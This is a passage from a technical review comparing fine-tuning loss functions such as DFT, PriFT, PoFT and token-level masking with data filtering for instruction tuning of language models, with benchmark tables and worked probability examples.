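| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 38.1 | 42.0 |

Frozen token weights beat DFT in every row, and in mathematics they increased the number of problems that the model could solve at all. The reference has to be the original base model. When Wang and colleagues trained the reference on as few as 2,000 examples beforehand, its token weights became much less useful.

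Frozen weights should also cope better with an error that many examples share. If a share $f_k$ of the examples has target $k$, and the model is flexible enough to give any prediction, the PriFT-prob loss is lowest when

$$p_k \propto b_k f_k.$$

Suppose the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and "Lyon" 0.01, and 60% of the examples say "Lyon". The final probability of "Lyon" is then only 1.5%, whereas the loss $-p$ would eventually raise it to 100%. The same happens with new facts. If the base model gives Gitega 0.01 and Bujumbura 0.90, and 90% of the examples name Gitega while the rest name Bujumbura, Gitega ends up with about 9%.

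Reweighting can also do worse than plain SFT when training is short. DFT scored lower than SFT with 10,000 medical examples, and Zhu and colleagues found that it still scored lower with 30,000 (33.1 against 36.0). With 100,000 examples it scored higher (38.1 against 35.7), and in mathematics it scored higher at all three sizes. The number of updates may matter more than the number of different examples. Zhu and colleagues trained for three epochs. Wang and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples for one epoch, which is about as many updates as three epochs on 30,000, and DFT again scored lower than SFT. A loss that raises low probabilities slowly would produce this pattern.

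The choice of data made as much difference as the choice of loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.1 in mathematics after plain SFT on 100,000 ScaleQuest-Math examples generated by a related Qwen model, about the same as after PriFT-mass on the usual NuminaMath data. PriFT-prob on ScaleQuest-Math reached 46.7. Training on the 7,400 training problems of GSM8K lowered the average from the untrained model's 21.0 to 18.8 at best. PriFT therefore couldn't make up for unsuitable data, although it improved on SFT with all three datasets.

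### Wrong answers in reasoning traces

Since $-p$ does so well in mathematics, it might also make wrong solutions less harmful there. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested both losses on right and wrong solutions in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, and a program sorted them by final answer into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers then trained four models on one set or the other. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

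| Model | Untrained | Cross-entropy, right | Cross-entropy, wrong | $-p$, right | $-p$, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

Across both losses, models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on right ones. Training on wrong solutions lowered accuracy by about 1.0 point on average with cross-entropy and 0.8 with $-p$. Because the wrong solutions did so little harm here, removing them or using a different loss to reduce their effect would have helped little.

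One of the wrong solutions shows why. The problem is to multiply a long chain of fractions from 8/4 to 2008/2004. The solution uses the fact that neighbouring terms cancel and writes out the steps, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and arrives at 503/2 instead of 502. Most of its text still demonstrates well how to solve such a problem. Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local slips like this one and exclude reasoning that has broken down completely. Wrong solutions also tend to come from harder problems, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as correctness.

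The models did more than memorise the mistakes. After cross-entropy training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on the same training problems, compared with 23.3 after training on right solutions. Wrong solutions also helped as additional data. With only 512 right solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 20.4 to 26.4. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew.

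### Long reasoning

The type of solution mattered far more than whether its answer was right. Yu and colleagues compared the losses on short solutions from NuminaMath (426 tokens on average), the right solutions from the experiment above (1,337 tokens), and long ones (9,062 tokens) that Qwen3-4B wrote in its "thinking" mode, where it tries out ideas and corrects itself before answering.

| Model | Short, cross-entropy | Short, $-p$ | Medium, cross-entropy | Medium, $-p$ | Long, cross-entropy | Long, $-p$ |
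|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

The large advantage of $-p$ on short solutions nearly disappears on medium ones and reverses on long ones. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often appear in the long solutions where the writer doubts a step or changes approach. Yu and colleagues argue that long reasoning contains many such hard-to-predict tokens, and that $-p$ undertrains them.

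The lengths of the models' own answers fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 29,000 tokens per answer after training with $-p$ and 14,000 after cross-entropy. On three of the five tests its average after $-p$ exceeded 31,000, so it had apparently not learned when to stop. Qwen3-4B-Base's answers were only half as long after $-p$ as after cross-entropy, so it seems to have picked up less of the long style. Yu and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each loss, so a higher learning rate might have helped $-p$.

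All three datasets are mathematical, so the subject alone does not determine which loss is better. A model may be able to do the mathematics in a solution without routinely checking and revising its work. For Qwen3-14B-Base, training with cross-entropy on long solutions instead of short ones added 27 points, about twice the gain from changing the loss on short solutions.

### Which tasks can do with less curation

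A loss that adapts to the model's uncertainty could avoid a fixed choice between cross-entropy and $-p$. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* proposes DEFT, which behaves like cross-entropy when the prediction is spread over many tokens and like $-p$ when it is concentrated on a few. In the paper's tests on seven models, DEFT reportedly beat cross-entropy in nearly all subjects, with especially clear gains on the most and least familiar tasks. DEFT should help where a model is unsure, but it can't tell whether an unlikely token is an error or a fact the model hasn't learned, as with "Lyon" and "Gitega".

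A loss that discounts unlikely tokens can reduce the need for curation when the base model already has the relevant knowledge and the data mainly teach it how to respond. The clearest case is familiar factual questions with some wrong labels, though the only direct evidence is one experiment with an unspecified amount of noise. The loss also raises scores considerably when the training data are short mathematical solutions, but wrong answers do so little harm there that the gain isn't evidence that the loss can replace checking them.

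Discounting unlikely tokens stops a model from learning when the data teach a new language, specialised facts, an unfamiliar format or a new way of reasoning, even if someone has carefully checked the responses. A developer can get a rough idea of the risk beforehand by running the base model on a sample of the data and reading the tokens with the lowest probabilities. If they are mostly punctuation and interchangeable wording, discounting them is fairly safe, but names, numbers and changes of approach are a reason to keep cross-entropy. The model's own predictions are also least useful for finding mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, so these tasks depend most on people or other sources to check the data.

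## Can a loss that consults other models replace filtering?

A base model's own probabilities can't separate "Lyon" from "Gitega", but another model's might. Fan and colleagues proposed a loss, Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning (PoFT), that takes part of its weight from several models already instruction-tuned by other developers. They ran it on the same data with and without three published filters, and this comparison is the most direct evidence on whether such a loss can replace filtering.

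### How PoFT weights a response

PoFT uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors. If two players have strengths $a$ and $b$, the first wins with probability $a/(a+b)$. In PoFT the competitors are language models, and the winner is the one that gives a training response the higher probability per token.

Let $q$ be the trained model's probability per token for a response $y$ of $N$ tokens:

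$$q = p(y \mid x)^{1/N}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Let $r$ be the same quantity for the reference models, again a geometric mean if there are several. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the trained model wins:

$$L = -\log \frac{q}{q+r} = -\log q + \log(q+r).$$

The term $-\log q$ is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over the tokens. The reference models stay fixed, so $r$ is a constant for each response, and differentiating with respect to $\log q$ gives

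$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log q} = -1 + \frac{q}{q+r} = -\frac{r}{r+q}.$$

For SFT, the derivative is $-1$, so PoFT makes the same update as SFT on each response, scaled by the weight $\tau = r/(r+q)$. The table gives this weight for two invented responses, one garbled and one good.

| Trained model's $q$ | Weight if garbled ($r = 0.02$) | Weight if good ($r = 0.50$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
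| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The weight depends on how the trained model compares with the references, so a low $r$ alone doesn't lower it. If all the models assign a response the same probability, its weight starts at 0.5, whether the response is garbled and unlikely or good and likely. The garbled response's weight falls only as the trained model learns it. PoFT therefore mainly limits memorisation, which is useful because networks tend to memorise isolated errors late in training.

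The formula also works in one case where DFT fails. A base model that tends to follow a question with another question gives a direct answer a low probability. Tuned models give that answer a high probability, so PoFT trains on it at nearly full strength.

But the weight applies to the whole response, and a single wrong word hardly changes it. If a correct answer of 100 tokens has $r = 0.50$, and we replace a name that the references give a probability of 0.9 with one they give 0.01, $r$ falls only to 0.48. At $q = 0.50$, the weight drops from 0.50 to 0.49. PoFT can slow the learning of gibberish and of answers to the wrong question, but it can't pick out one false name in a long, otherwise normal reply.

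Other losses use a reference model differently. PriFT-prob weights each token by the frozen base model's probability, so it discounts unlikely tokens from the first step. With the same reference, PoFT would initially weight every response at 0.5, because $q$ and $r$ would be equal. Qin and Springenberg's iw-SFT, as described in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, sets the weight to the trained model's probability divided by the reference's, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.02, the weight is 1.8, whereas PoFT's formula would give 0.06. Qin and Springenberg designed iw-SFT for curated data, where a response that the model has begun to learn is presumably worth learning faster.

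### Ordinary, corrupted and low-quality data

Fan and colleagues used three reference models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yi-6B-Chat and Zephyr-7B-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B tuned on the UltraChat conversations. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and averaged each model's scores on the six original tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows results after the last epoch.

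| Training data | Mistral, SFT | Mistral, PoFT | Llama-3, SFT | Llama-3, PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 63.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| OpenHermes | 61.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| ShareGPT | 63.7 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

PoFT is ahead in all six comparisons, but its lead exceeds half a point only on OpenHermes, a set of about 240,000 pairs. About 60% of Mistral's gain there comes from GSM8K, where its score rose from 38.0 to 43.8. Llama-3's gain is spread more evenly over the tests. On MT-Bench, Mistral's score rose from 5.1 to 5.9 with OpenHermes and by 0.2 with each of the other datasets.

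Some of the OpenHermes gain reflects how long training lasted. With SFT, Llama-3 averaged 64.3 over the epochs but ended at 63.1, so stopping earlier would have recovered part of the difference. Mistral's scores had a standard deviation across epochs of 1.6 points with SFT and 0.5 with PoFT. A developer who doesn't know when to stop would benefit from PoFT's steadier scores even if the two methods' best checkpoints were equally good.

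Fan and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the spread of the reference models' scores. The scores vary more on OpenHermes than on the other two datasets, so the weights differ more between examples. To test this, they added 50,000 corrupted examples to OpenHermes, about 17% of the resulting mixture. They corrupted the examples by pairing instructions with random responses and by inserting, deleting or changing characters. The gap between PoFT and SFT widened, mostly because the SFT model got markedly worse over successive epochs.

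This kind of noise is easy for PoFT to handle because tuned models give low probabilities to misspelt words and irrelevant answers. The most harmful mistakes are fluent and recur in the same form, and the experiment contained none of these by design.

Mistral-7B was also trained for ten epochs on Alpaca and ten on Dolly, two datasets with a reputation for uneven quality. Performance dropped sharply in the first epochs with both losses, then recovered steadily with PoFT but kept declining with SFT. This is consistent with the idea that PoFT limits memorisation, but the main experiments lasted only three or four epochs, and longer training gives a model more opportunity to memorise.

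In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues used a different loss for the examples they had corrupted. It reverses the comparison, training the model to give the response a lower probability than the references do. The loss becomes $-\log \frac{r}{r+q}$, and its derivative with respect to $\log q$ is $+\frac{q}{r+q}$, so training lowers $q$, but with less force once $q$ is well below $r$. Ordinary weighting can't do this because, as Li and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, a non-negative weight can shrink an update but never reverse its direction.

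The reversed version initially performed worse than a PoFT model trained only on the original data, but it was more stable later and reached a higher peak. That peak rose further when the number of corrupted examples doubled to 100,000. Training the model against known bad examples may therefore be more useful than deleting them, but someone still has to identify them first, as filtering requires.

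### The loss and the filters on the same data

To compare PoFT with filtering, Fan and colleagues filtered OpenHermes with IFD, InsTag and DEITA, which score examples by difficulty, by number of tags, and by complexity and quality, respectively. A fourth filter kept the examples to which the reference models gave the highest probability per token, the same score that PoFT uses in its weight. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on each subset with both losses.

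| Filter | SFT | PoFT | Gain from PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 |
| IFD | 64.71 | 64.95 | 0.24 |
| InsTag | 64.04 | 64.27 | 0.23 |
| DEITA | 64.31 | 64.49 | 0.18 |
| Reference models' score | 62.14 | 64.69 | 2.55 |

Each published filter raised the SFT score by 2.1 to 2.8 points. PoFT on the full data achieved between 57% and 75% of that gain, depending on the filter, and added only about 0.2 points after filtering. If the effects of IFD and PoFT were independent, the two together would have reached about 66.3 instead of 64.95, so filtering and PoFT are largely substitutes here.

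One explanation may be that both approaches limit overfitting. PoFT does so through its weights, and a filter by shortening training, since fewer examples mean fewer updates per epoch. The filters might also remove the examples that PoFT would have discounted, but IFD and InsTag hardly measure whether a response is right, so they are unlikely to have removed most of the bad ones.

The size of the subsets matters for this explanation, but the paper's phrase "filter out 20% of data" could mean that the methods removed a fifth of the data or kept a fifth. The experiment also had no random subset of the same size, so it can't show how much of the filters' gain came from their choice of examples. This is a serious omission because IFD did worse than every random sample when Xia and colleagues used it on the larger OpenHermes 2.5.

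There may also be a limit to how far instruction tuning can raise this average. Mistral-7B scored 63.7 after plain SFT on ShareGPT, slightly higher than with PoFT on OpenHermes, and no version of it in the table exceeds 65. If there is such a limit, the gains from any two methods will overlap, regardless of how the methods treat bad examples.

Filtering by the reference models' own score gives the opposite result. With SFT, this filter added only 0.2 points, but PoFT then gained 2.55. The filter and the loss use the same score, so they should have overlapped most here. The result also conflicts with the explanation based on spread, because keeping only high-scoring examples narrows the range of scores and should have reduced PoFT's advantage. Either PoFT helps in some way other than distinguishing good examples from bad, such as restraining the model on all of them, or one of the two runs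 scored unusually high or low by chance.

The most direct way to use the reference models is to have them write the training data. Fan and colleagues replaced the OpenHermes responses with new ones from each reference model and trained Mistral-7B on them with SFT. The scores were 63.2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses, 62.3 with Zephyr's and 60.2 with Yi's. Two of the three beat the 61.9 from the original responses, and Llama-3's came within 0.4 points of PoFT, although Fan and colleagues describe the result as a degradation. Nobody tried PoFT on the rewritten responses, so it is unclear whether combining the two would raise the score further.

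### How much the differences can bear

The filter comparison reports one run per cell, and the gains after the three published filters are too small to judge from single runs. Wang and colleagues trained eight versions of a mathematics model, including SFT and PriFT, three times each, and the standard deviations of average accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 points. Their tests were different, but a gap of 0.2 points between two single runs would not be surprising in either setting.

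Another experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that chance plays a similar role in their results. They tried three ways of combining the reference models' scores on OpenHermes. Averaging them gave 63.5, taking the lowest score for each response gave 64.1, and taking the highest gave 64.3. Averaging did worst by 0.6 points, although it should have fallen between the other two if being strict or lenient mattered.

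Still, PoFT beat SFT in all ten comparisons in the two tables above, including those on filtered data, which would be unlikely if PoFT had no advantage. The advantage may be small, or it may come from the training settings. Fan and colleagues varied the learning rate up to tenfold in search of better results, but didn't publish SFT's score at each rate. SFT with a lower learning rate might have closed part of the gap.

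The filter comparison also relies on a single average of six tests. Five of these are multiple-choice, so they measure what a model knows better than they measure how well it writes a response. Such an average can hide large gains and losses on individual tests. In an experiment in *ZGCM-1* (2026), strict quality filtering cut a training pool from about 2.08 million examples to 1.145 million and raised the mean of six tests from 67.8 to 68.8. The score on BBH, a reasoning test, rose by ten points, while the score on one programming test fell by six. Without BBH, filtering would have lowered the mean by almost a point. A different choice of tests could have put PoFT ahead of the filters, or further behind.

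The loss doesn't clearly take less computation than filtering either. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so each reference model of similar size adds a fraction $1/(3E)$ to the computation for $E$ epochs. With three references and three epochs, PoFT takes a third more computation than SFT. A filter also has to score the pool, but it then saves computation by shrinking the training set.

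### What the reference models pass on

PoFT assumes that tuned models can recognise useful data, an ability they acquired from other people's curation. The company 01.AI, for instance, tuned Yi-6B-Chat on fewer than 10,000 examples, and its engineers checked every one. A developer who uses such a model to weight a messy dataset relies on this work without having to repeat it.

On OpenHermes, the choice of reference model affects PoFT's score, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it works as a reference. With a single reference, PoFT scored 64.3 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 64.2 with Zephyr and 63.0 with Yi, even though Zephyr has the lowest leaderboard average of the three (58.2, compared with 60.3 for Yi and 68.2 for Llama-3). With Llama-3 or Zephyr alone, PoFT about equals SFT after InsTag or DEITA filtering, so the filters' lead depends partly on averaging all three models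 in PoFT. On UltraChat and ShareGPT, the choice of reference made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they took PriFT-prob's weights from another model. A general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 15.9 to 17.0 in mathematics when a specialised model of the same size supplied the weights. But the specialised model fell from 31.4 to 30.4 when the weights came from a larger specialised model instead of its own frozen copy, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 63.7% to 59.9%. A stronger model's probabilities may be a better guide to which answers are right, but they also reflect its own phrasing, which differs from the smaller model's.

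Reference models also pass on their mistakes. If several of them learned the same misconception, they assign a high probability to responses that repeat it, and PoFT treats those responses like good ones. Averaging over three models protects only against errors they don't share. A reference model trained on the same dataset is not an independent check. Zephyr, for example, was trained to reproduce UltraChat's responses, including any errors in them.

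Having a model judge its own training data seems to work even less well. *RobustFT* (2024) reports that, on data with noisy responses, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on examples it selected itself performed worse than one trained on all the data. The paper concludes that language models can't reliably find noise unaided and proposes a separate procedure for detecting it.

Some methods obtain a reference from a small set of trusted examples instead of from another developer. RHO-Loss, a selection method, trains a reference model on held-out data and prefers examples on which the current model's loss is much higher than the reference's. PoFT's weight rises with the same kind of difference, since $\log r - \log q$ is the trained model's loss per token minus the references' loss. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) matches RHO-Loss without training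 the extra model. Methods that use trusted examples depend explicitly on curation, because the user has to supply the examples. They may be the only option for a rare language or a specialised field, where no competent tuned model exists.

### Later comparisons of data and loss

No independent group seems to have repeated PoFT's comparison with filters. Later experiments have tested combinations of other losses and other choices of data, and their results conflict on whether changing the loss and changing the data can substitute for each other.

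Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four sets of solutions to the same problems, about 34,000 in all. The first set came from the NuminaMath collection and the second from GPT-5.2. For the third, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B itself wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers kept a correct one. GPT-5.2 polished the kept solutions to make the fourth. A separate model graded the quality of each set. The accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

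| Solutions | Quality grade | SFT | DFT | Gain from DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 1.78 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 6.8 |
| Model's own, polished by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 19.6 | 34.1 | 14.5 |
| Model's own | 1.47 | 22.7 | 37.1 | 14.3 |

Replacing the NuminaMath solutions with ones the model wrote itself added about six points under either loss, so the effects of data and loss were almost additive. GPT-5.2's solutions were the best set for SFT and the worst for DFT, so choosing the data before the loss is risky. The quality grade would have been a bad filter, since the set with the lowest grade produced the best model. But none of the sets contained deliberately wrong answers. They differed mainly in style and in how closely they resembled the model's own writing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a loss can replace the removal of errors.

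PriFT's results fit better with the idea that a loss can replace filtering. Its lead over SFT on ScaleQuest-Math, where the data already suited the model and the loss had less to correct, was less than half its lead on NuminaMath.

Which loss is better can depend on the amount of data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, generated school mathematics problems and set their difficulty exactly by the number of arithmetic operations. DFT was less sensitive than SFT to a poor choice of difficulty, and it could do better when the problems were too hard for a small training set. With more examples, DFT stopped improving sooner and SFT overtook it. The effect of filtering similarly depended on the amount of data. On a collection of real problems, removing the longest tenth of the solutions helped when the training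 set was small and did harm when it was large.

*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) first filters out examples using a rough estimate of their usefulness, then computes precise weights only for those that remain, because weights based on noisy estimates made training unstable. With 5% of the data or less, it beat selection-only methods at most training sizes, and its lead was largest for the smallest subsets.

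## How different are choosing data and changing the loss?

Filters and changed losses both set how much each part of the training data counts, so the weighted loss introduced earlier covers them both. It only has to run over the training examples $i$ as well as the tokens $t$ of each response:

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_t w_{i,t} \log p(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

A filter gives every token of an example the same weight, 0 or 1, and fixes it before training. DFT gives each token its own weight, the probability $p$, and recomputes it at every step. Including an example twice has much the same effect as giving it a weight of 2, so changing the mixture of sources also amounts to weighting examples. Developers can combine methods by multiplying their weights, as they do when they filter a dataset and then train on it with DFT.

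A filter and DFT differ in whether the weight applies to examples or tokens, whether it is graded, and whether it changes during training. Some methods change only one of these, which helps show how much each matters.

The formula also covers the instruction's tokens, which SFT normally gives a weight of 0. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave them a weight of 1, a method they call instruction modelling. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of seven datasets of 1,000 to 14,000 examples. For every dataset, the average score on 18 academic tests was 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than with the usual loss. But only one of the seven new models scored above the base model's 49.3, so the extra weight mostly limited the damage that tuning did to existing abilities.

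Including instruction tokens in the loss roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score for two datasets with long instructions and short responses (from 4.4 to 9.8 and from 5.1 to 10.1), but hardly changed it for LIMA. Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. If an instruction has 240 tokens and its response has 10, the instruction accounts for 96% of the tokens in the loss, so memorising the response lowers the loss much less than it would if only the response counted. The drawback is that the model is also trained to predict every misspelt word in the instructions, whereas prompt masking helps to make clumsy instructions harmless.

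### Whole examples or single tokens

A filter that removes a response because of one bad sentence also removes the sound sentences around it. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, avoid this by making the choice between 0 and 1 for each token. They train a copy of the base model on a fifth of the data and use it as the reference model. Each remaining token then gets the score

$$s = \log p_{\text{reference}} - \log p_{\text{base}},$$

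which is high if the brief training made the token easier to predict. The method keeps the 60% of tokens with the highest scores across the whole dataset and masks the rest. A masked token stays in the text as context for later tokens, but has no loss of its own.

Suppose the reference model has learned to answer questions directly. The probability of "The" at the start of the reply about France might rise from 0.01 to 0.90, for a score of 4.5, so training keeps it. DFT would give it a weight of 0.01. "Paris" might rise from 0.90 to 0.92 and score 0.02. The mask probably drops it, which matters little because the model already predicts it. An isolated "Lyon" that stays at 0.01 scores zero and is dropped too, but so is the correct "Gitega" if only one example mentions it. If the dataset repeats the Lyon error, the reference model learns it and the score rises. The score therefore measures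 whether the dataset makes a token predictable, not whether the token is correct.

In a second version, the reference model changes during training. It selects tokens from one fifth of the data, trains on them, and then scores the next fifth. LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 49.9 on seven tests after training on all tokens, 52.0 with the fixed reference and 53.0 with the changing one. A random 60% of tokens gave 49.4. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average rose from 56.7 to 58.9 with the fixed reference and 59.2 with the changing one. The paper also reports that Mistral-7B rose from 54.1 to 55.2 with the fixed reference, but the individual scores without cleaning average 54.6, which roughly halves the gain.

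With the 8B model and the changing reference, the whole gain came from TruthfulQA, a test whose questions tempt people into common misconceptions, and TydiQA, a test that covers many languages. A filter based on language models' ratings had also cut the data from 300,000 examples to 50,000 beforehand. Most of the 40% of tokens that the mask removed were therefore probably correct but uninformative.

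Pang and colleagues derive a condition under which masking should help. In their bound on the model's error, the share of tokens with the wrong keep-or-drop label counts in full, while the error due to limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. With ten million tokens, 60% of them kept and the bound's confidence parameter at 0.05, masking improves the bound if it lowers the share of wrong labels by just 0.03 percentage points. The calculation treats tokens as independent draws, which they are not, but it suggests that masking many tokens does little harm when the dataset is large.

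In *Forgetting*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) used the same score to compare whole examples with single tokens. They either ignored the low-scoring data or trained against it by giving it negative weights. The table shows average scores on five tests over three training runs.

| Model | All tokens | Ignore examples | Ignore tokens | Train against examples | Train against tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
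| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 30.4 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.2 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 59.3 |

Ignoring individual tokens beat ignoring whole examples by 1.5 to 2.9 points. This is good evidence that discarding whole examples wastes useful training data, at least when the score is designed for tokens. A score for whole responses, such as a stronger model's rating, has no obvious token-level version to compare it with.

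### Hard choices or graded weights

*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* makes the opposite change, giving whole examples graded weights. The method needs a set of trusted examples. For each training example, it finds the three most similar trusted ones, places them in the prompt and measures how far the loss on the training example's response falls. It turns these scores into weights by rescaling them within each batch, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, however good or bad the batch is overall.

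The researchers tested the method on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 solutions as trusted and corrupted 40% of the rest by dropping steps, shuffling steps or substituting a weaker model's solution. Accuracy is in per cent. The last row uses a different score, which measures how much a training example helps when used as a worked example for the trusted problems.

| Training data and method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
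|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Original solutions | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Corrupted solutions, all with weight 1 | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| Corrupted, graded weights | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| Corrupted, top half of each batch | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Corrupted, top 5% chosen before training | 78.9 | 80.8 |
| Corrupted, graded weights from the other score | 72.4 | 76.2 |

With the same score, graded weights and hard choices gave nearly the same result on LLaMA and differed by at most 2.5 points on Qwen. With the same graded weights, changing the score lowered results by about seven points on both models. How well the score identified bad examples mattered more here than whether it set a filter or a weight. The table does not include a model trained only on the 1,000 trusted solutions, which might have come close to these results, since the models already solved most of the problems before training.

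Graded weights are more convenient because they need no cut-off. In a test on questions from Yahoo Answers, the researchers compared filtering with weighting by asking a language model which method's response was closer to the reference answer. Keeping the top quarter of examples was almost as good as weighting, winning 48.7% of comparisons, but keeping the top half or the top tenth won only about 40%.

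Updating the weights during training made little difference. Models with scores recomputed three, five or nine times won 51 to 53% of comparisons against a model with scores computed once at the start. PriFT's results with a frozen base model showed that fixed weights can even be better for losses that use the model's own probabilities.

The score is higher for answers that resemble the trusted examples, and it can miss content errors. For instance, the paper compares two answers to a request for types of facial recognition technology. The answer that wrongly includes fingerprints and iris scans scores 15.4, while the one that lists four real types scores 5.6.

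### Choosing likely text instead of discounting unlikely text

Selection can also decide which response a model sees for a given instruction. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collect several responses to each instruction from existing datasets or other models. Their method, GRAPE, keeps the response with the highest probability under the base model and then trains with ordinary cross-entropy.

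By choosing different responses, GRAPE can achieve much of what a prior-leaning loss achieves by reweighting tokens. Suppose a model gives ten tokens in a 100-token response a probability of 0.01 and the rest 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the pushes on the target tokens' scores add up to 18.9. DFT reduces the total to 8.2, mainly by giving almost no weight to the ten unlikely tokens. GRAPE might instead select another 100-token response to the same instruction with only two such tokens, which would reduce the total to 11.8 under cross-entropy.

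Choosing data and changing the loss differ in how they treat the unlikely tokens that remain in the data. GRAPE gives these tokens full weight in the loss, so the model can still learn to begin an answer with "The". It works well when the unlikely tokens are one of several valid wordings, because it swaps the wording and keeps the instruction. But if the responses differ on a fact, GRAPE tends to choose the answer that is more likely under the base model, picking "Paris" over "Lyon" but also "Bujumbura" over "Gitega".

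Zhang and colleagues' main test used about 1.03 million responses to 350,400 instructions, which came from the training data of two openly documented models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Every row of the table uses the same instructions, and each figure is an average of six scores.

| Response used for each instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
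| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| All responses | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Most likely (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

(The paper's table labels the first row "Highest", apparently by mistake, since the text describes a lowest-probability baseline that appears nowhere else.) Training on more probable responses gave better results for all three models. GRAPE also beat training on all responses, so adding the other responses made the results worse.

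However, likely text is not always better. When Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on solutions written by fine-tuned versions of those models, their average scores were four to seven points lower than with the original data. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety. Qian and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a specialised mathematics model on its own correct solutions, so the outcome probably depends on how good the model's own answers are.

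### Undoing a bad lesson

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that a loss with non-negative weights can at most ignore a bad token, but limits this claim to the token's direct effect. Other examples can still correct the error. An example that names Paris lowers the score of "Lyon", and this correction can extend to other contexts through the shared parameters. If the data contain no such counterexample, giving the bad token a weight of zero only prevents further damage.

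Taheri and colleagues use negative weights to train the model against tokens. They divide the tokens into the 70% with the highest scores and the remaining 30%, and subtract the average loss of the second group from that of the first:

$$L = L_{\text{high}} - \lambda L_{\text{low}}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ rises steadily from zero to about 0.25 during training. By the end, a low-scoring token has a weight of about −0.58 relative to a high-scoring one, because each term is an average over a different number of tokens. In the earlier table, training against tokens beat ignoring them by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

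A negative weight lowers the target's score and raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives "Paris" 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.01, training against "Lyon" mostly raises "Paris". Training against "Gitega" would mostly raise "Bujumbura". The downward push also gets slightly stronger as the target becomes less likely, which is one reason to keep $\lambda$ small. In PoFT's reversed loss, the push fades instead.

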